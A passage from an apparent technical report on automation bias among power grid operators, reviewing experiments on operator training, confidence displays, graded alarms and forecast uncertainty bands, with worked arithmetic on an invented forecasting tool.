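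Trainers can also show operators how the tool fails. They might replay an evening when the wind forecast was badly wrong and have operators plan from that forecast before revealing the outcome. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, students who had experienced an early failure made fewer commission errors. But a simulator can reproduce only known failures, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of a fixed response to each fault. She also warned that artificially increasing the rate of computer failures would make operators distrust the system.

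The last method is to rehearse the loss of the tool. Such losses happen often enough to justify the time. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations* refers to 521 energy management system (EMS) events that utilities reported voluntarily between October 2013 and April 2019, or nearly eight a month. To prepare for a total loss, the North American Transmission Forum published a "Spare Tire" approach in 2017 for running the grid after both the main and backup control systems have failed. NERC and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees it, studied how to restore the grid after a blackout without SCADA or an EMS, according to BIC Magazine's *FERC, NERC issue report on grid restoration absent SCADA, EMS*.

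For an advisory tool, operators could rehearse one evening a month by planning without its recommendations, then comparing their plan with the tool's. For process plants, Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift. This practice would maintain the independent knowledge operators need to test advice. It would not teach them to notice wrong advice, because they would know the tool was off, whereas a bad recommendation looks like a good one. Operators would need separate practice at that, and at noticing when a program has stopped without warning and left its last results on the screen.

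### Training as a stopgap

Training can start at once, but that does not make it effective. A course that operators complete but do not apply protects nobody, and managers who see a record of completed courses may believe they have dealt with the problem. Nimmo complains that plant managers neglect training. Nimmo also lists the findings of Britain's Health and Safety Executive on the 1994 explosion at Texaco's Pembroke plant, which injured 26 people. Operators were poorly trained for a long and stressful disturbance, but they also faced too many alarms, which were badly prioritised, and displays that did not help them understand what was happening. Better training would not have fixed the alarms or displays.

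Defenders of training can reply that during a redesign, the only alternative to training is doing nothing. If a new display is three years away, even a modest improvement in checking is worth having until then. Suppose the made-up tool issues 1,000 recommendations a year, 50 of them wrong, and training raises the share that operators check from 60% to 70%. Wrong actions then fall from 26 a year to 22, or 12 fewer over three years.

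The reply fails if training delays the redesign. Suppose the new version withholds 30 of the 50 wrong recommendations, which cuts wrong actions to about 10 a year without training. Three years on the old tool and one on the new, all without training, would then produce 3 × 26 + 10 = 88 wrong actions. If training made the problem seem less urgent and postponed the redesign by a year, four years on the old tool with training would produce 4 × 22 = 88, so the delay would cancel the benefit of training. More effective training could offset a longer delay, so the argument depends partly on how well training works.

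A company can have sound reasons to keep part of its existing control system permanently, which could leave operators with the same display indefinitely. According to ENTSO-E, the system may have only just gone into service, several companies may share it, or nothing on the market may match the quality of its results. The association's slides for its *Vendor Agnostic Solutions Communication Event* (2025) state that it aims to produce documents to help companies write tenders. Until those documents exist, each buyer has to write its own requirements.

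Training meant as a stopgap becomes permanent in practice if a utility renews the contract or buys a major upgrade without asking for the missing information, or if the redesign has no budget and no date. A utility can guard against this by recording, when it approves the training, which change to the tool the training stands in for and when it can next demand that change.

This test applies only to training that makes up for a gap in the display. If the forecasting program already estimates its own uncertainty, teaching operators to remember typical forecast errors substitutes for displaying that estimate, and much of that teaching should end once it is on the screen. After any redesign, operators will still need to know how power divides among lines and how to run the grid without the tool.

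## What experiments show about training

Training protects the grid only if it changes what people do when the tool is wrong. Experiments show that some kinds of training achieve very little, but they do not show that training cannot prevent automation bias, as *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* claims. The most direct test is the second NASA experiment by Skitka, which compared training against a display change and against having a second person watch the same screen.

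### Three remedies in one experiment

Skitka reused the cockpit simulation from the first experiment, with the same imperfect aid and a similar warning about it. This time 144 students took part, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six directions that the instruments contradicted.

In each pair, one student did the tracking and pressed all the buttons. The other helped watch the instruments while doing 75 two-digit multiplications, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Half the crews saw the word "Verify" with every direction from the aid.

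Each crew also received one of three lessons. Some crews were told that they could check the aid's directions against the instruments, and others that they had to. A third group was told that they had to check, and also learned about automation bias and its two kinds of error. They were taught to avoid one by verifying every direction and the other by watching the instruments when the aid gives no alert.

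| Lesson | Average commission errors, out of 6 | Share of wrong directions followed |
|---|---|---|
| You can check the aid | 3.84 | 64% |
| You must check the aid | 3.31 | 55% |
| You must check the aid, plus an explanation of automation bias | 2.59 | 43% |

The group that learned about automation bias made significantly fewer commission errors than either of the other groups. Its members had also received the instruction to verify, so the drop from 3.31 to 2.59 is the effect of adding the explanation. In Skitka's study, the instruction alone produced a smaller drop that was not statistically significant. This is a problem for any utility whose only training on a new tool is a line in a procedure telling operators to confirm its output.

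Neither the "Verify" prompt nor the second crew member detectably affected commission errors. Omission errors averaged 1.85 out of six, and nothing in the experiment detectably changed them, although the explanation of automation bias included instructions to students on how to avoid them.

Skitka's analysis compared 96 crews, about 32 per lesson. Given how much the omission scores varied, groups of that size would reliably reveal only differences of about 1.3 errors or more, some 70% of the average. The analysis could easily have missed a lesson that prevented a third of omission errors. The prompt was tested with 48 crews on each side, enough to reveal a difference of about one commission error but not half of one. The experiment therefore rules out large effects from the prompt and the second person, but not modest ones.

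Skitka's study found that training beat a display change, but it tested only a short lesson and a single added word. The students practised for five minutes, so the result is weak evidence about a course that lasts days. The word "Verify" appeared with every direction, right or wrong, and so gave no hint about which ones to doubt. Advocates of better displays can fairly object that this leaves their proposals untested. The second crew member had the same aid and a distracting job, which makes the arrangement a poor stand-in for an independent check.

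While Skitka tested students, collaborators at NASA's Ames Research Center ran a parallel simulation with professional pilots. The pilots also showed automation bias, so the bias is not limited to undergraduates with minutes of practice. However, all of the pilots flew in two-person crews, so the simulation could not show whether the second pilot caught anything that one pilot would have missed.

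### Letting trainees meet the failure

Psychologists in Berlin asked whether letting people experience the tool's failures works better than telling them about errors, as Skitka's lesson did. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes their experiment with 24 engineering students, one of whom was excluded for not following the procedure. The students supervised a simulated life-support system that Manzey and colleagues also used in later work.

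The students spent a first session of four hours learning to find and repair faults by hand. In a second session, on another day, they learned to work with an aid that raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and listed the repair steps. The researchers warned everyone that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half the students, the aid failed to flag two of the ten practice faults. These students kept a log of every fault, so the experimenter could tell them after each 20-minute unit how well they had done. For the other half, the aid flagged and diagnosed all ten practice faults correctly.

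The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, failed to flag the tenth, handled two more, failed to flag the thirteenth and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

| Students who missed | After missed alarms in training | After a warning only |
|---|---|---|
| The first unflagged fault | 18.2% | 80% |
| The next unflagged fault | 18.2% | 22.2% |

The warning alone barely helped students catch the first unflagged fault. The percentages fit 8 of 10 students missing it after a warning and 2 of 11 after practice. The groups were tiny, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be luck. The result also shows that training can reduce omission errors, which Skitka's lesson had not done. The practised students also checked more readings when no alarm was showing, a useful habit in a control room. They opened about 19 a minute, against 14 for those who had only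 heard the warning.

The difference between the groups had disappeared by the next unflagged fault, roughly twenty minutes later, because one real miss had taught the warned students what two staged misses had taught the others. On the grid, the real miss might be an overloaded line, which is the best argument for staging the lesson in a simulator. The result also suggests that an operator who has already seen a tool fail on the job may need the exercise less than a new colleague does.

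Practice with missed alarms did not reduce commission errors. When the aid gave its wrong diagnosis at the end, 74% of the students followed it, split almost equally between the two groups. Neither group had seen the aid misdiagnose a fault before then. On average, students opened only 60% of the readings relevant to checking a diagnosis. Those who caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, while those who followed it had opened 49%.

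In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper (2006), which Bahner and colleagues summarise, students met false diagnoses in training instead of missed alarms. Afterwards they checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard a warning, but they looked at the instruments no more often when no alarm was showing. That last result came from an exploratory analysis and deserves less weight. Still, in both experiments people became warier of the function that had failed in training and went on trusting the other one.

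It helps designers if distrust stays with the function that failed, since operators should distrust the part of a tool that fails and keep using the part that works. But it also makes more work for trainers. For example, a grid tool might flag future overloads and also recommend switching plans to relieve them. An exercise in which it recommends a bad plan will probably not teach operators to look for overloads it has failed to flag. Bahner and colleagues therefore recommended that training include failures of every automated function. Distrust may not always stay with one function, however, because Muir and Moray found in 1996 that it spread from one function of a system to another.

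The share of students who followed a wrong diagnosis in these Berlin experiments also varied more than any of the remedies would explain. Manzey and colleagues note that it ranged from 21% to 75% in two earlier studies with closely related tasks. Details of the aid and the instructions evidently matter a great deal.

### Courses about AI

Newer trials test general courses on how AI systems work and go wrong, which are closer to what an employer would buy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the most relevant trial, which was randomised and ran from June to August 2025 with 44 physicians from several institutions in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in what large language models can do, how to write prompts for them and how to evaluate their output critically.

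Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians were offered unaltered recommendations, and the other half were offered recommendations with errors the researchers had planted in three of the six cases. Three assessors, who did not know which group a physician was in, scored the reasoning. Physicians offered the unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those offered the flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). Physicians offered the unaltered advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the others.

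Only half of the cases contained errors, so the average probably understates the harm in those that did. Physicians also didn't have to look at the advice, and about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for practising doctors. Some physicians in the flawed-advice group may therefore never have seen the errors.

The trial cannot show whether 20 hours of training reduce automation bias because, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, it had no untrained group. The course roughly halved the damage if untrained physicians would have lost 30 points to the same planted errors, but had no effect if they would have lost 14. Measuring the effect of training would require four groups, with trained and untrained physicians each receiving either sound or flawed advice. The trial does show that bias persists after a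 course of this length and is large enough to matter to patients. A utility that sends its operators on a comparable course should expect them to keep following some wrong recommendations.

Trials of shorter classroom lessons have had mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI-literacy lesson improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. It cites a 2025 trial, co-written by Aru, in which a short AI-literacy intervention did not reduce over-reliance on wrong recommendations from ChatGPT. A lesson could well help students use a tool more thoughtfully without making them better at resisting it when it is wrong.

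Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied how users' own errors affect the advice they get from chatbots. Chatbots tend to agree with the people they are talking to, so a user's mistaken belief can come back as apparent confirmation. Training in AI literacy and prompting improved the chatbot's advice because it less often directly mirrored users' wrong rankings. However, users' mistakes still influenced its answers and lowered users' final performance. Koyuturk and colleagues suggest that literacy alone may not be enough and call for system-level changes. The study has little bearing on most of today's grid tools, such as load forecasts, which do not change in response to an operator's opinion, but it would apply to a control room assistant that operators talk to.

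Skitka's design remains unusual because most of these trials tested a course without also changing the interface. Sánchez makes a similar observation about the best-known trial of physicians using GPT-4. Physicians scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%, but the researchers did not test whether training, structured prompting or interface design could bring the physicians closer to the model's score. The physicians gained almost nothing from a tool that outperformed them, so a course that taught them only to be suspicious of it would have missed most of the available benefit.

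### Whether experience protects

Years of practice may do more than a short course, and the clearest test of this comes from radiology. Sánchez reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Beside each image was a rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The suggested rating was always right in the first ten cases, to build up the product's credibility, and wrong in 12 of the next 40.

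| Experience | Correct with right suggestions | Correct with wrong suggestions | Drop, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced readers were more than twice as likely as beginners to resist it, but they still gave the wrong rating more often than the right one. Readers with moderate experience did barely better than beginners. The experiment exaggerates the problem, because the suggestions were wrong in 30% of cases, too often for a product to stay in clinical use for long, and because nothing depended on the readings. The ranking by experience still applies outside the experiment, as does the finding that even the most experienced readers were often misled.

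Smaller studies had similar results. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, incorrect AI feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of trainee radiologists working from written breast-imaging cases, the odds of automation bias were about a tenth as high in the more senior group as in the junior group. The study had few participants, and according to its discussion section, larger trials are needed before anyone relies on that figure.

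Experienced people make omission errors too. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service. When the AI had failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI's prompts. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately filled the test with AI errors. But the readers were working professionals, and their task resembles reading a contingency list that is missing one line.

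Experts' advantage may also depend on the display. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online crowd workers who judged educational questions under several kinds of AI support. It measured over-reliance as the share of wrong answers people gave when the AI's suggestion was wrong. When the screen showed only the AI's label, the rate was 66.0% for tutors and 75.5% for crowd workers. When it showed written reasoning without highlighting, the two groups did not differ significantly. This is weak evidence that the gap disappeared, since the samples may have been too small to detect one, but it raises the possibility that fluent explanations reduce the protection expertise gives against over-reliance.

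The most encouraging comparison comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), in which Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave an aircraft identification task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and 702 members of the public of similar age who had attended university. After identifying an aircraft, each person received advice from what they were told was an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. In the easier rounds, where people could verify the answer by eye, the cadets switched to wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. In a statistical model covering only the trials with wrong advice, the predicted rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

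Both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in roughly 45% of trials. If the cadets had just been more reluctant to take advice, they should have rejected more of the correct advice too. So it seems a group can be less biased without rejecting more correct advice, which would be the aim of operator training.

Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training produced the difference. West Point teaches cadets about AI and about decisions with serious consequences, but it also selects them, and they know they may use such systems in combat. Before any advice appeared, the cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft, compared with 52% for the public. A difference remained after the statistical model allowed for this. The public also answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time AI had become far more familiar. The experiment could not measure omission errors.

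The researchers described the system giving the advice as either extensively tested or still in testing. Cadets, the trained group, changed their answers almost twice as often when the system was described as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while the public barely distinguished between the two (11.7% against 11.4%). Paying attention to a tool's test record is sensible, but in this experiment the description was no guide to whether the advice was right, because the researchers had assigned correct and incorrect advice at random. An operator who has learned to heed reliability information will also heed it when it is worthless, so this kind of training helps only if the information is accurate.

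### How long the effect lasts

The experiments on training rarely lasted longer than an afternoon, whereas operators train at intervals of months or years. Students in Skitka's study took the test right after a lesson and five minutes of practice. Those in Bahner's study learned to use the aid and encountered its failures on the same day.

The longest follow-up comes from the 88-student experiment on early failures of the aid. *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, was the first published account of the experiment and tracked both the students' trust in the aid and their behaviour. Trust fell sharply after the early failure and recovered gradually over about 20 correct diagnoses. Students who had met the early failure checked as thoroughly at the end of the session as at the start, and the time spent checking did not differ significantly between the groups.

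Bainbridge feared that staged failures would make operators distrust the system. Here a single failure had a more lasting effect on the habit than on trust. If the same held in a control room, training could change the habit without leaving operators permanently suspicious of a good tool. But 20 correct diagnoses might correspond to only a few weeks of a day-ahead tool's output, and nobody in these experiments retested participants after a month to see whether the habit had lasted.

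Daily work between training courses may affect skill more than the courses do. Sánchez reports a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies performed without the AI. In the three months before it was introduced, 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these procedures, compared with 22.4% in the three months after. The study had no control group, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some or all of the drop. If the finding holds up, daily use of a good tool can erode a skill within months, even among people with long experience. A refresher course every year or two would then leave long periods in which the skill could decline.

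### What more checking buys

The base case of the made-up tool shows what these effects could be worth. Suppose training raises the share of the 1,000 recommendations that the operator checks from 60% to 80%, and the operator still catches 80% of the errors among them:

50 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.8) = 18

Wrong actions fall from 26 to 18, or by 31%. That is close to the result in Skitka's experiment, where students who learned about automation bias made 33% fewer commission errors than those who were told they could check the aid. The assumption is a fair guess at what a modest lesson might achieve, if operators responded as the students did and the effect lasted.

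Preventing eight wrong actions would take 200 more checks, or 25 for each, and about 190 of the checks would confirm recommendations that were right. At five minutes each, the checks would take about 17 hours, which is little when spread over a year of quiet evenings but a lot during a storm. If operators add checks mainly when they have time, and the tool errs mainly in unusual weather, the checks will prevent fewer than eight wrong actions. Operators may also reject good recommendations by mistake. If they rejected 5% of the good ones they checked, the extra checks would lead them to reject nine or ten more. Whether preventing eight wrong actions is worth this depends on the stakes, since rejecting a sound plan may only waste some money, while carrying out a bad one may cut off a town.

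The calculation also assumes that the extra checks are as careful as the old ones. The table shows the results for less careful checks and for some other possibilities.

| After training | Share checked | Errors caught among those checked | Wrong actions | Extra checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 60% | 80% | 26 | 0 |
| More checks, equally careful | 80% | 80% | 18 | 200 |
| More checks, less careful | 80% | 60% | 26 | 200 |
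| Same number of checks, more careful | 60% | 90% | 23 | 0 |
| More checks, more careful | 80% | 90% | 14 | 200 |
| Every recommendation checked | 100% | 80% | 10 | 400 |

If the operator checks a third more recommendations but checks each less carefully, the benefit can vanish even as the utility's records show a clear improvement in compliance. The Berlin experiments suggest that this is a real danger. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 24 of the 42 students with an aid rejected the wrong diagnosis, and 11 accepted it after opening every reading they needed. Even if all 24 had also opened every reading they needed, full checks caught the error at most 24 times in 35, or 69%. The same calculation for the 88-student experiment gives a maximum of 94%. The made-up figure of 80% lies between the two, but nobody has measured how often full checks by control room operators catch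 such errors.

In this calculation, early experience of a failure appears to reduce wrong actions far more than a lesson does. A reduction as large as the one Reichenbach and colleagues observed, from 20.4% to 4.5%, would bring the 26 wrong actions down to about 6. Checking more often would not be enough, because an operator who checked every recommendation and caught 80% of the errors would still carry out 10 wrong actions. The operator would also have to check more carefully. The estimate is fragile because only 11 of the 88 students made the error, but it gives trainers a reason to spend scarce simulator time on recommendations that look sound but are wrong.

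## What experiments show about confidence displays and uncertainty visualization

Most of the extra checks that training produces confirm correct advice. A confidence display could make better use of operators' time by directing their checks to the recommendations most likely to be wrong. This works only if the tool's confidence drops when it is wrong and operators respond to a low figure by checking.

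### Where the numbers come from

A program that sorts cases into categories, such as "overload" and "no overload", usually computes a score for each category. Developers convert the highest score into a percentage using past cases. If outputs with a score near 0.8 were right 70% of the time, the screen should show 70%.

Forecasting programs often run an ensemble, which is the same calculation repeated with slightly different weather or models, and measure how far the results spread. A method that takes less computation uses only past errors. If nine in ten earlier evening forecasts came within 200 megawatts of the actual wind output, the program draws a band 200 megawatts above and below tonight's forecast.

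Designers can show a system's confidence as a percentage beside its recommendation, as a colour, or as a graded alarm, which replaces a single alert with several levels of likelihood. They can show a forecast's uncertainty with a fan chart, a line with shaded bands that usually widen further into the future.

### Calibration and discrimination

To measure calibration, an engineer sorts past outputs into groups by stated confidence and finds the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy in each group. The engineer then averages the gaps, giving more weight to groups with more cases:

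calibration error = Σ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here N is the number of outputs and nₖ is the number in group k. A perfectly calibrated tool has an error of zero, but the result depends on how the engineer forms the groups. The made-up tool marked 1,000 recommendations as 90% likely to be right, and 900 of them were right, so its calibration error is zero when they are treated as a single group. If the engineer separates icy days from the rest, the error is 6 percentage points: 0.1 × 30 for the icy days plus 0.9 × 3.3 for the others.

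Discrimination is a different property, the tendency of a tool to give lower confidence to its wrong answers than to its right ones. The base case, with 50 wrong recommendations among 1,000, shows how one property can be present without the other. The table compares three displays a vendor might put on that tool.

| Display | Stated confidence | Actual accuracy | Calibration error | Errors marked with the lower figure |
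|---|---|---|---|---|
| One figure for everything | 95% on all 1,000 | 95% | 0 points | None |
| Two figures, accurate | 98% on 900, 65% on 100 | 98.3% and 65% | 0.3 points | 35 of 50 |
| Two figures, overconfident | 99% on 900, 90% on 100 | 98.3% and 65% | 3.1 points | 35 of 50 |

The display that shows the same figure for every recommendation is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the operator choose what to check. The overconfident display is the worst calibrated of the three but marks the same 100 recommendations as the accurate one. A common score for discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong recommendation has a lower figure than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. The single-figure display scores 0.5, no better than chance, and the other two each score 0.82.

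Calibration matters when operators weigh a tool's stated confidence against the stakes. If plans marked 90% succeed only 65% of the time, an operator who thinks they are accepting a 10% risk is accepting a 35% risk. Engineers can correct overconfident figures fairly easily by relabelling them from past records, but this doesn't fix poor discrimination, because the tool lacks the information to separate its good answers from its bad ones.

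### When the grid no longer resembles the training data

Developers measure calibration and discrimination on past cases, so the results hold only while new cases resemble the old ones. Suppose a program learned to predict overloads from years in which a region had few solar parks. After many more are built, power on a bright spring afternoon flows along paths the program has rarely seen. The program still computes a confidence score, as it does for any input, and that score is not necessarily low on unfamiliar cases. The stated confidence is then too high. Discrimination also fails, because the unfamiliar afternoons, where errors cluster, can get the same high scores as ordinary days.

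A neural network's training can be narrow. The program that Wenskovitch and colleagues evaluated, for example, had been trained only on line and transformer outages in one model of one network. The layout was fixed, so the training did not cover the layouts that result when an operator splits a substation.

If the network model wrongly shows a line in service, every run in an ensemble uses that same wrong model, and the results agree closely but are wrong. A narrow spread means that the result does not depend much on the inputs the developers varied, which may have included the weather but not the network.

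Utilities could recheck calibration on recent data, but this takes time with a tool that runs once a day. Even if the tool's stated 90% confidence is accurate, chance alone could make it right anywhere from about 80% to 100% of the time over 30 evenings. Utilities therefore could not reliably tell from a month of records that its true accuracy had fallen to 80%.

### Pilots with an icing aid

The strongest trial with professionals comes from aviation. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a neural-network aid that helped pilots detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a simulator whose cockpit moved with the simulated flight. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half received continually updated information about its confidence.

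Pilots with the updated information had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

Pilots in the comparison group already knew the aid's average reliability, which is what a course can teach, but they still did worse than pilots who could see how confident the aid was at that moment. This supports the argument that operators cannot learn from training whether a particular output is wrong.

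A pilot who treats the wrong kind of icing feels the result quickly, and part of the benefit came from pilots trying a different response after the first one failed. A grid operator who approves a switching plan the evening before gets no such feedback until the next day. That part of the benefit may not carry over to day-ahead work, though it could apply to an operator relieving an overload in real time.

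The pilots' display was presumably somewhat related to the aid's errors. People may respond just as readily to reliability information that is unrelated to errors, as the West Point cadets did to the description of a system's testing. If operators treat confidence figures the same way, a figure that poorly distinguishes correct outputs from errors will draw their attention away from the errors.

### Graded alarms

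Much of the research on graded alarms, also called likelihood alarms, uses simulations of process control. An ordinary alarm has a single threshold, which designers often set low so that the alarm misses nothing. This causes many false alarms, and people start to ignore them. Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021) note in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* that a major grid disturbance can generate hundreds or even thousands of alarms.

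*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) compared an ordinary alarm with two graded ones. Forty-four master's students worked on a simplified simulation of a chemical plant control room. They calculated chemical orders by subtracting three-digit numbers while an automatic system tested containers of the finished product. When the system raised an alert, the student had five seconds to decide whether to order a repair and could not consult any other information.

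Thirty of the 100 containers were faulty. All three versions of the system raised 68 alerts, of which about 29 were real, and differed only in how they graded the alerts. Students practised on 100 containers, with a sound after each wrong decision, and then learned the true share of real faults in each grade, so they knew what the calibrated display meant.

| Alarm | Alerts in each grade (share real) | Alerts students acted on | Estimated needless repairs | Estimated faults left unrepaired |
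|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grade | 68 red (43%) | 38 of 68 | 22 | 13 |
| Two grades | 16 red (88%), 52 yellow (29%) | 16 red, 12 yellow | 10 | 12 |
| Three grades | 16 red (88%), 18 amber (50%), 34 yellow (18%) | 16 red, 12 amber, 1 yellow | 9 | 9 |

The last two columns are calculated from the other figures. The calculation assumes that students chose at random within a grade, because they had no other information, and leaves out the one or so faults that raised no alert. Wiczorek and colleagues found significantly fewer wrong decisions with two grades than with one, and fewer still with three. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs. There was no significant difference in missed faults, which matter more for safety.

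One reason may be that the students lost the same two points for a needless repair as for a missed fault. Acting on an alert that was less than 50% likely to be real therefore lost them points on average, so it made sense to ignore yellow alerts. Operators who expect a missed overload to do far more harm than a needless check should respond to lower-grade alerts, but only if their instructions and managers make that difference clear.

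The students' behaviour also raises a doubt about adding grades. They acted on most amber alerts but on only one of the 34 yellow ones, treating yellow like green, although about six of those 34 containers were faulty. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that students may have reduced the grades to two, in which case a plain alarm with a higher threshold might have worked just as well. Grid operators could likewise stop reading low-grade warnings.

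Students in this experiment could not check an alarm, whereas system operators usually can. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, by contrast, let people check whether an alarm was valid in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*. When checking took more effort, graded alarms had no benefit over ordinary ones. The advantage of graded alarms may therefore depend on how easily the operator can check a warning.

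Developers can go further and withhold the tool's output when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that, in a study with clinicians, this approach reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, cases in which a clinician misses a condition the patient has. The equivalent on the grid is an overload that nobody notices. The finding supports alerting the operator when the tool's confidence is low instead of staying silent.

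### Forecast bands

A band around a forecast gives the operator something a single line cannot, the chance of a particular bad outcome. Suppose the wind forecast for 7 p.m. is 1,200 megawatts and the grid has enough reserve to cope if the output is as low as 900. Starting another power plant would cost $20,000, and running short would cost $400,000. Both figures are invented. Paying for the plant is worthwhile if

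probability of a shortage × $400,000 > $20,000

which means whenever the probability is above 5%. A 90% band leaves out 10% of outcomes, and if these divide evenly, the wind has a 5% chance of falling below the band's lower edge. The operator can then read the decision off the chart: start the plant if the lower edge is under 900 megawatts. With only the line at 1,200, the operator has to guess.

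An uncertainty band, like a confidence percentage, can be miscalibrated or uninformative. A 90% band is calibrated if nine in ten outcomes fall inside it. But a band that always extends 300 megawatts either side of the forecast can meet that test over a year and still give an experienced operator no new information, because the operator already knows the forecast's average error. A useful band is wider on evenings when the forecast is less reliable.

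This argument rests on arithmetic and assumes that operators read the chart as intended. An operator could mistake the edges of the band for hard limits, or look only at the line in the middle. McGuirl and Sarter studied an aid that diagnosed icing, and Wiczorek and colleagues studied alarms about containers, so their results apply to forecast bands only by analogy. Trials with working forecasters and system operators would have to compare their reserve decisions with and without the band, over enough evenings to include some large forecast errors.

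Automation bias may be harder to avoid when operators rely on forecasts. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, most of the studies that found automation bias used prognostic tasks, in which people predict something that has not happened yet, and the greater difficulty of such tasks can increase the bias. A person reading an X-ray can look at the image again, but an operator cannot check this evening's wind in advance, so the uncertainty band may be the only sign of trouble on the screen.

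### Trials closer to the control room

There is little evidence from power grids. In the pilot by Wenskovitch and colleagues, a single participant worked in a replica control room at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. The participant resolved seven problems on a standard test network, such as the loss of a line that would cause voltages to collapse, with and without the neural-network program. The program recommended actions as text on a large monitor.

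The participant was slower with the program on four of the seven problems and generally solved the problems about equally well with or without it. On five of the seven, the participant rated trust in the program about one point lower, on a five-point scale, than trust in the written operating procedures. Trust was lower because the program identified places by number, while operators know substations by name, and because it often recommended cutting off customers, which operators regard as a last resort. The participant solved every problem without cutting off customers. Interpreting the recommendation also took longer than solving the problem unaided, so in many cases the participant ignored it.

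When the problem was the loss of a transformer, the participant changed the grid about half as much with the program's help as on the first attempt without it. But the participant also ran more checks to confirm the recommendation and took almost twice as long, despite having already solved the same problem. One person's results cannot show what operators in general would do, but they suggest that a confidence figure would not have been useful for this tool until its developers had fixed the recommendations. Wenskovitch and colleagues also doubt that greater transparency alone would be enough to build trust.

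A larger trial in process control also found people disregarding the advice. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, studied 92 people, most of them master's students in chemical engineering, who ran a simulated formaldehyde plant through three equipment failures. Each person was in one of four equal groups with different screens and procedures, and only one group had an AI system that suggested what to do.

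Many people in that group followed the on-screen procedures instead. Some turned to the AI only when they had too little time to work through a procedure. When the two sources seemed to conflict, people became confused and stopped using the AI. Several did not notice its suggestions right away. Amazu and colleagues report these as observations made during the sessions. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (2024), their companion article on the same trial, leaves the comparison of the groups' performance for later analysis.

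Using the AI only under time pressure is worrying, because operators who have no time to follow a procedure also have no time to check the AI's advice. A confidence display could help most at such moments, if operators can read it at a glance.

Colour is the obvious way to do that, but control rooms already use it for other purposes. In the formaldehyde simulator, red, orange and yellow showed how serious an alarm was, whereas in the experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, red, amber and yellow showed how likely an alert was to be real. An operator whose screen used both schemes could mistake an uncertain warning of a blackout for a minor one. Amazu and colleagues also saw one participant press the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue.

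### When explanations help

Some tools display the reasons for a recommendation, with or without a confidence figure. An explanation can reduce over-reliance if it makes the advice quicker to check. For example, a switching tool might show that its plan depends on 300 megawatts of wind power from the coast. The operator can compare that number with the meters and reject the plan if the turbines have stopped. A fluent paragraph about the plan's general merits gives the operator nothing to check and another reason to agree.

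Cassiadoro and colleagues want any tool that assesses risk in a grid control room to show which factors it uses and how it combines them, so that operators can judge how far to rely on it. Their recommendation draws on decades of experience in control rooms, but they did not test it.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Spitzer and colleagues in which misleading explanations lowered people's performance even when the AI's suggestion was right. Written reasoning may also have removed the advantage that tutors had over online crowd workers in *AI Knows Best?*. A utility that adds explanations to a tool should therefore test them on wrong recommendations as well as right ones, because a persuasive explanation for a bad plan is worse than none.

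### The effort of checking

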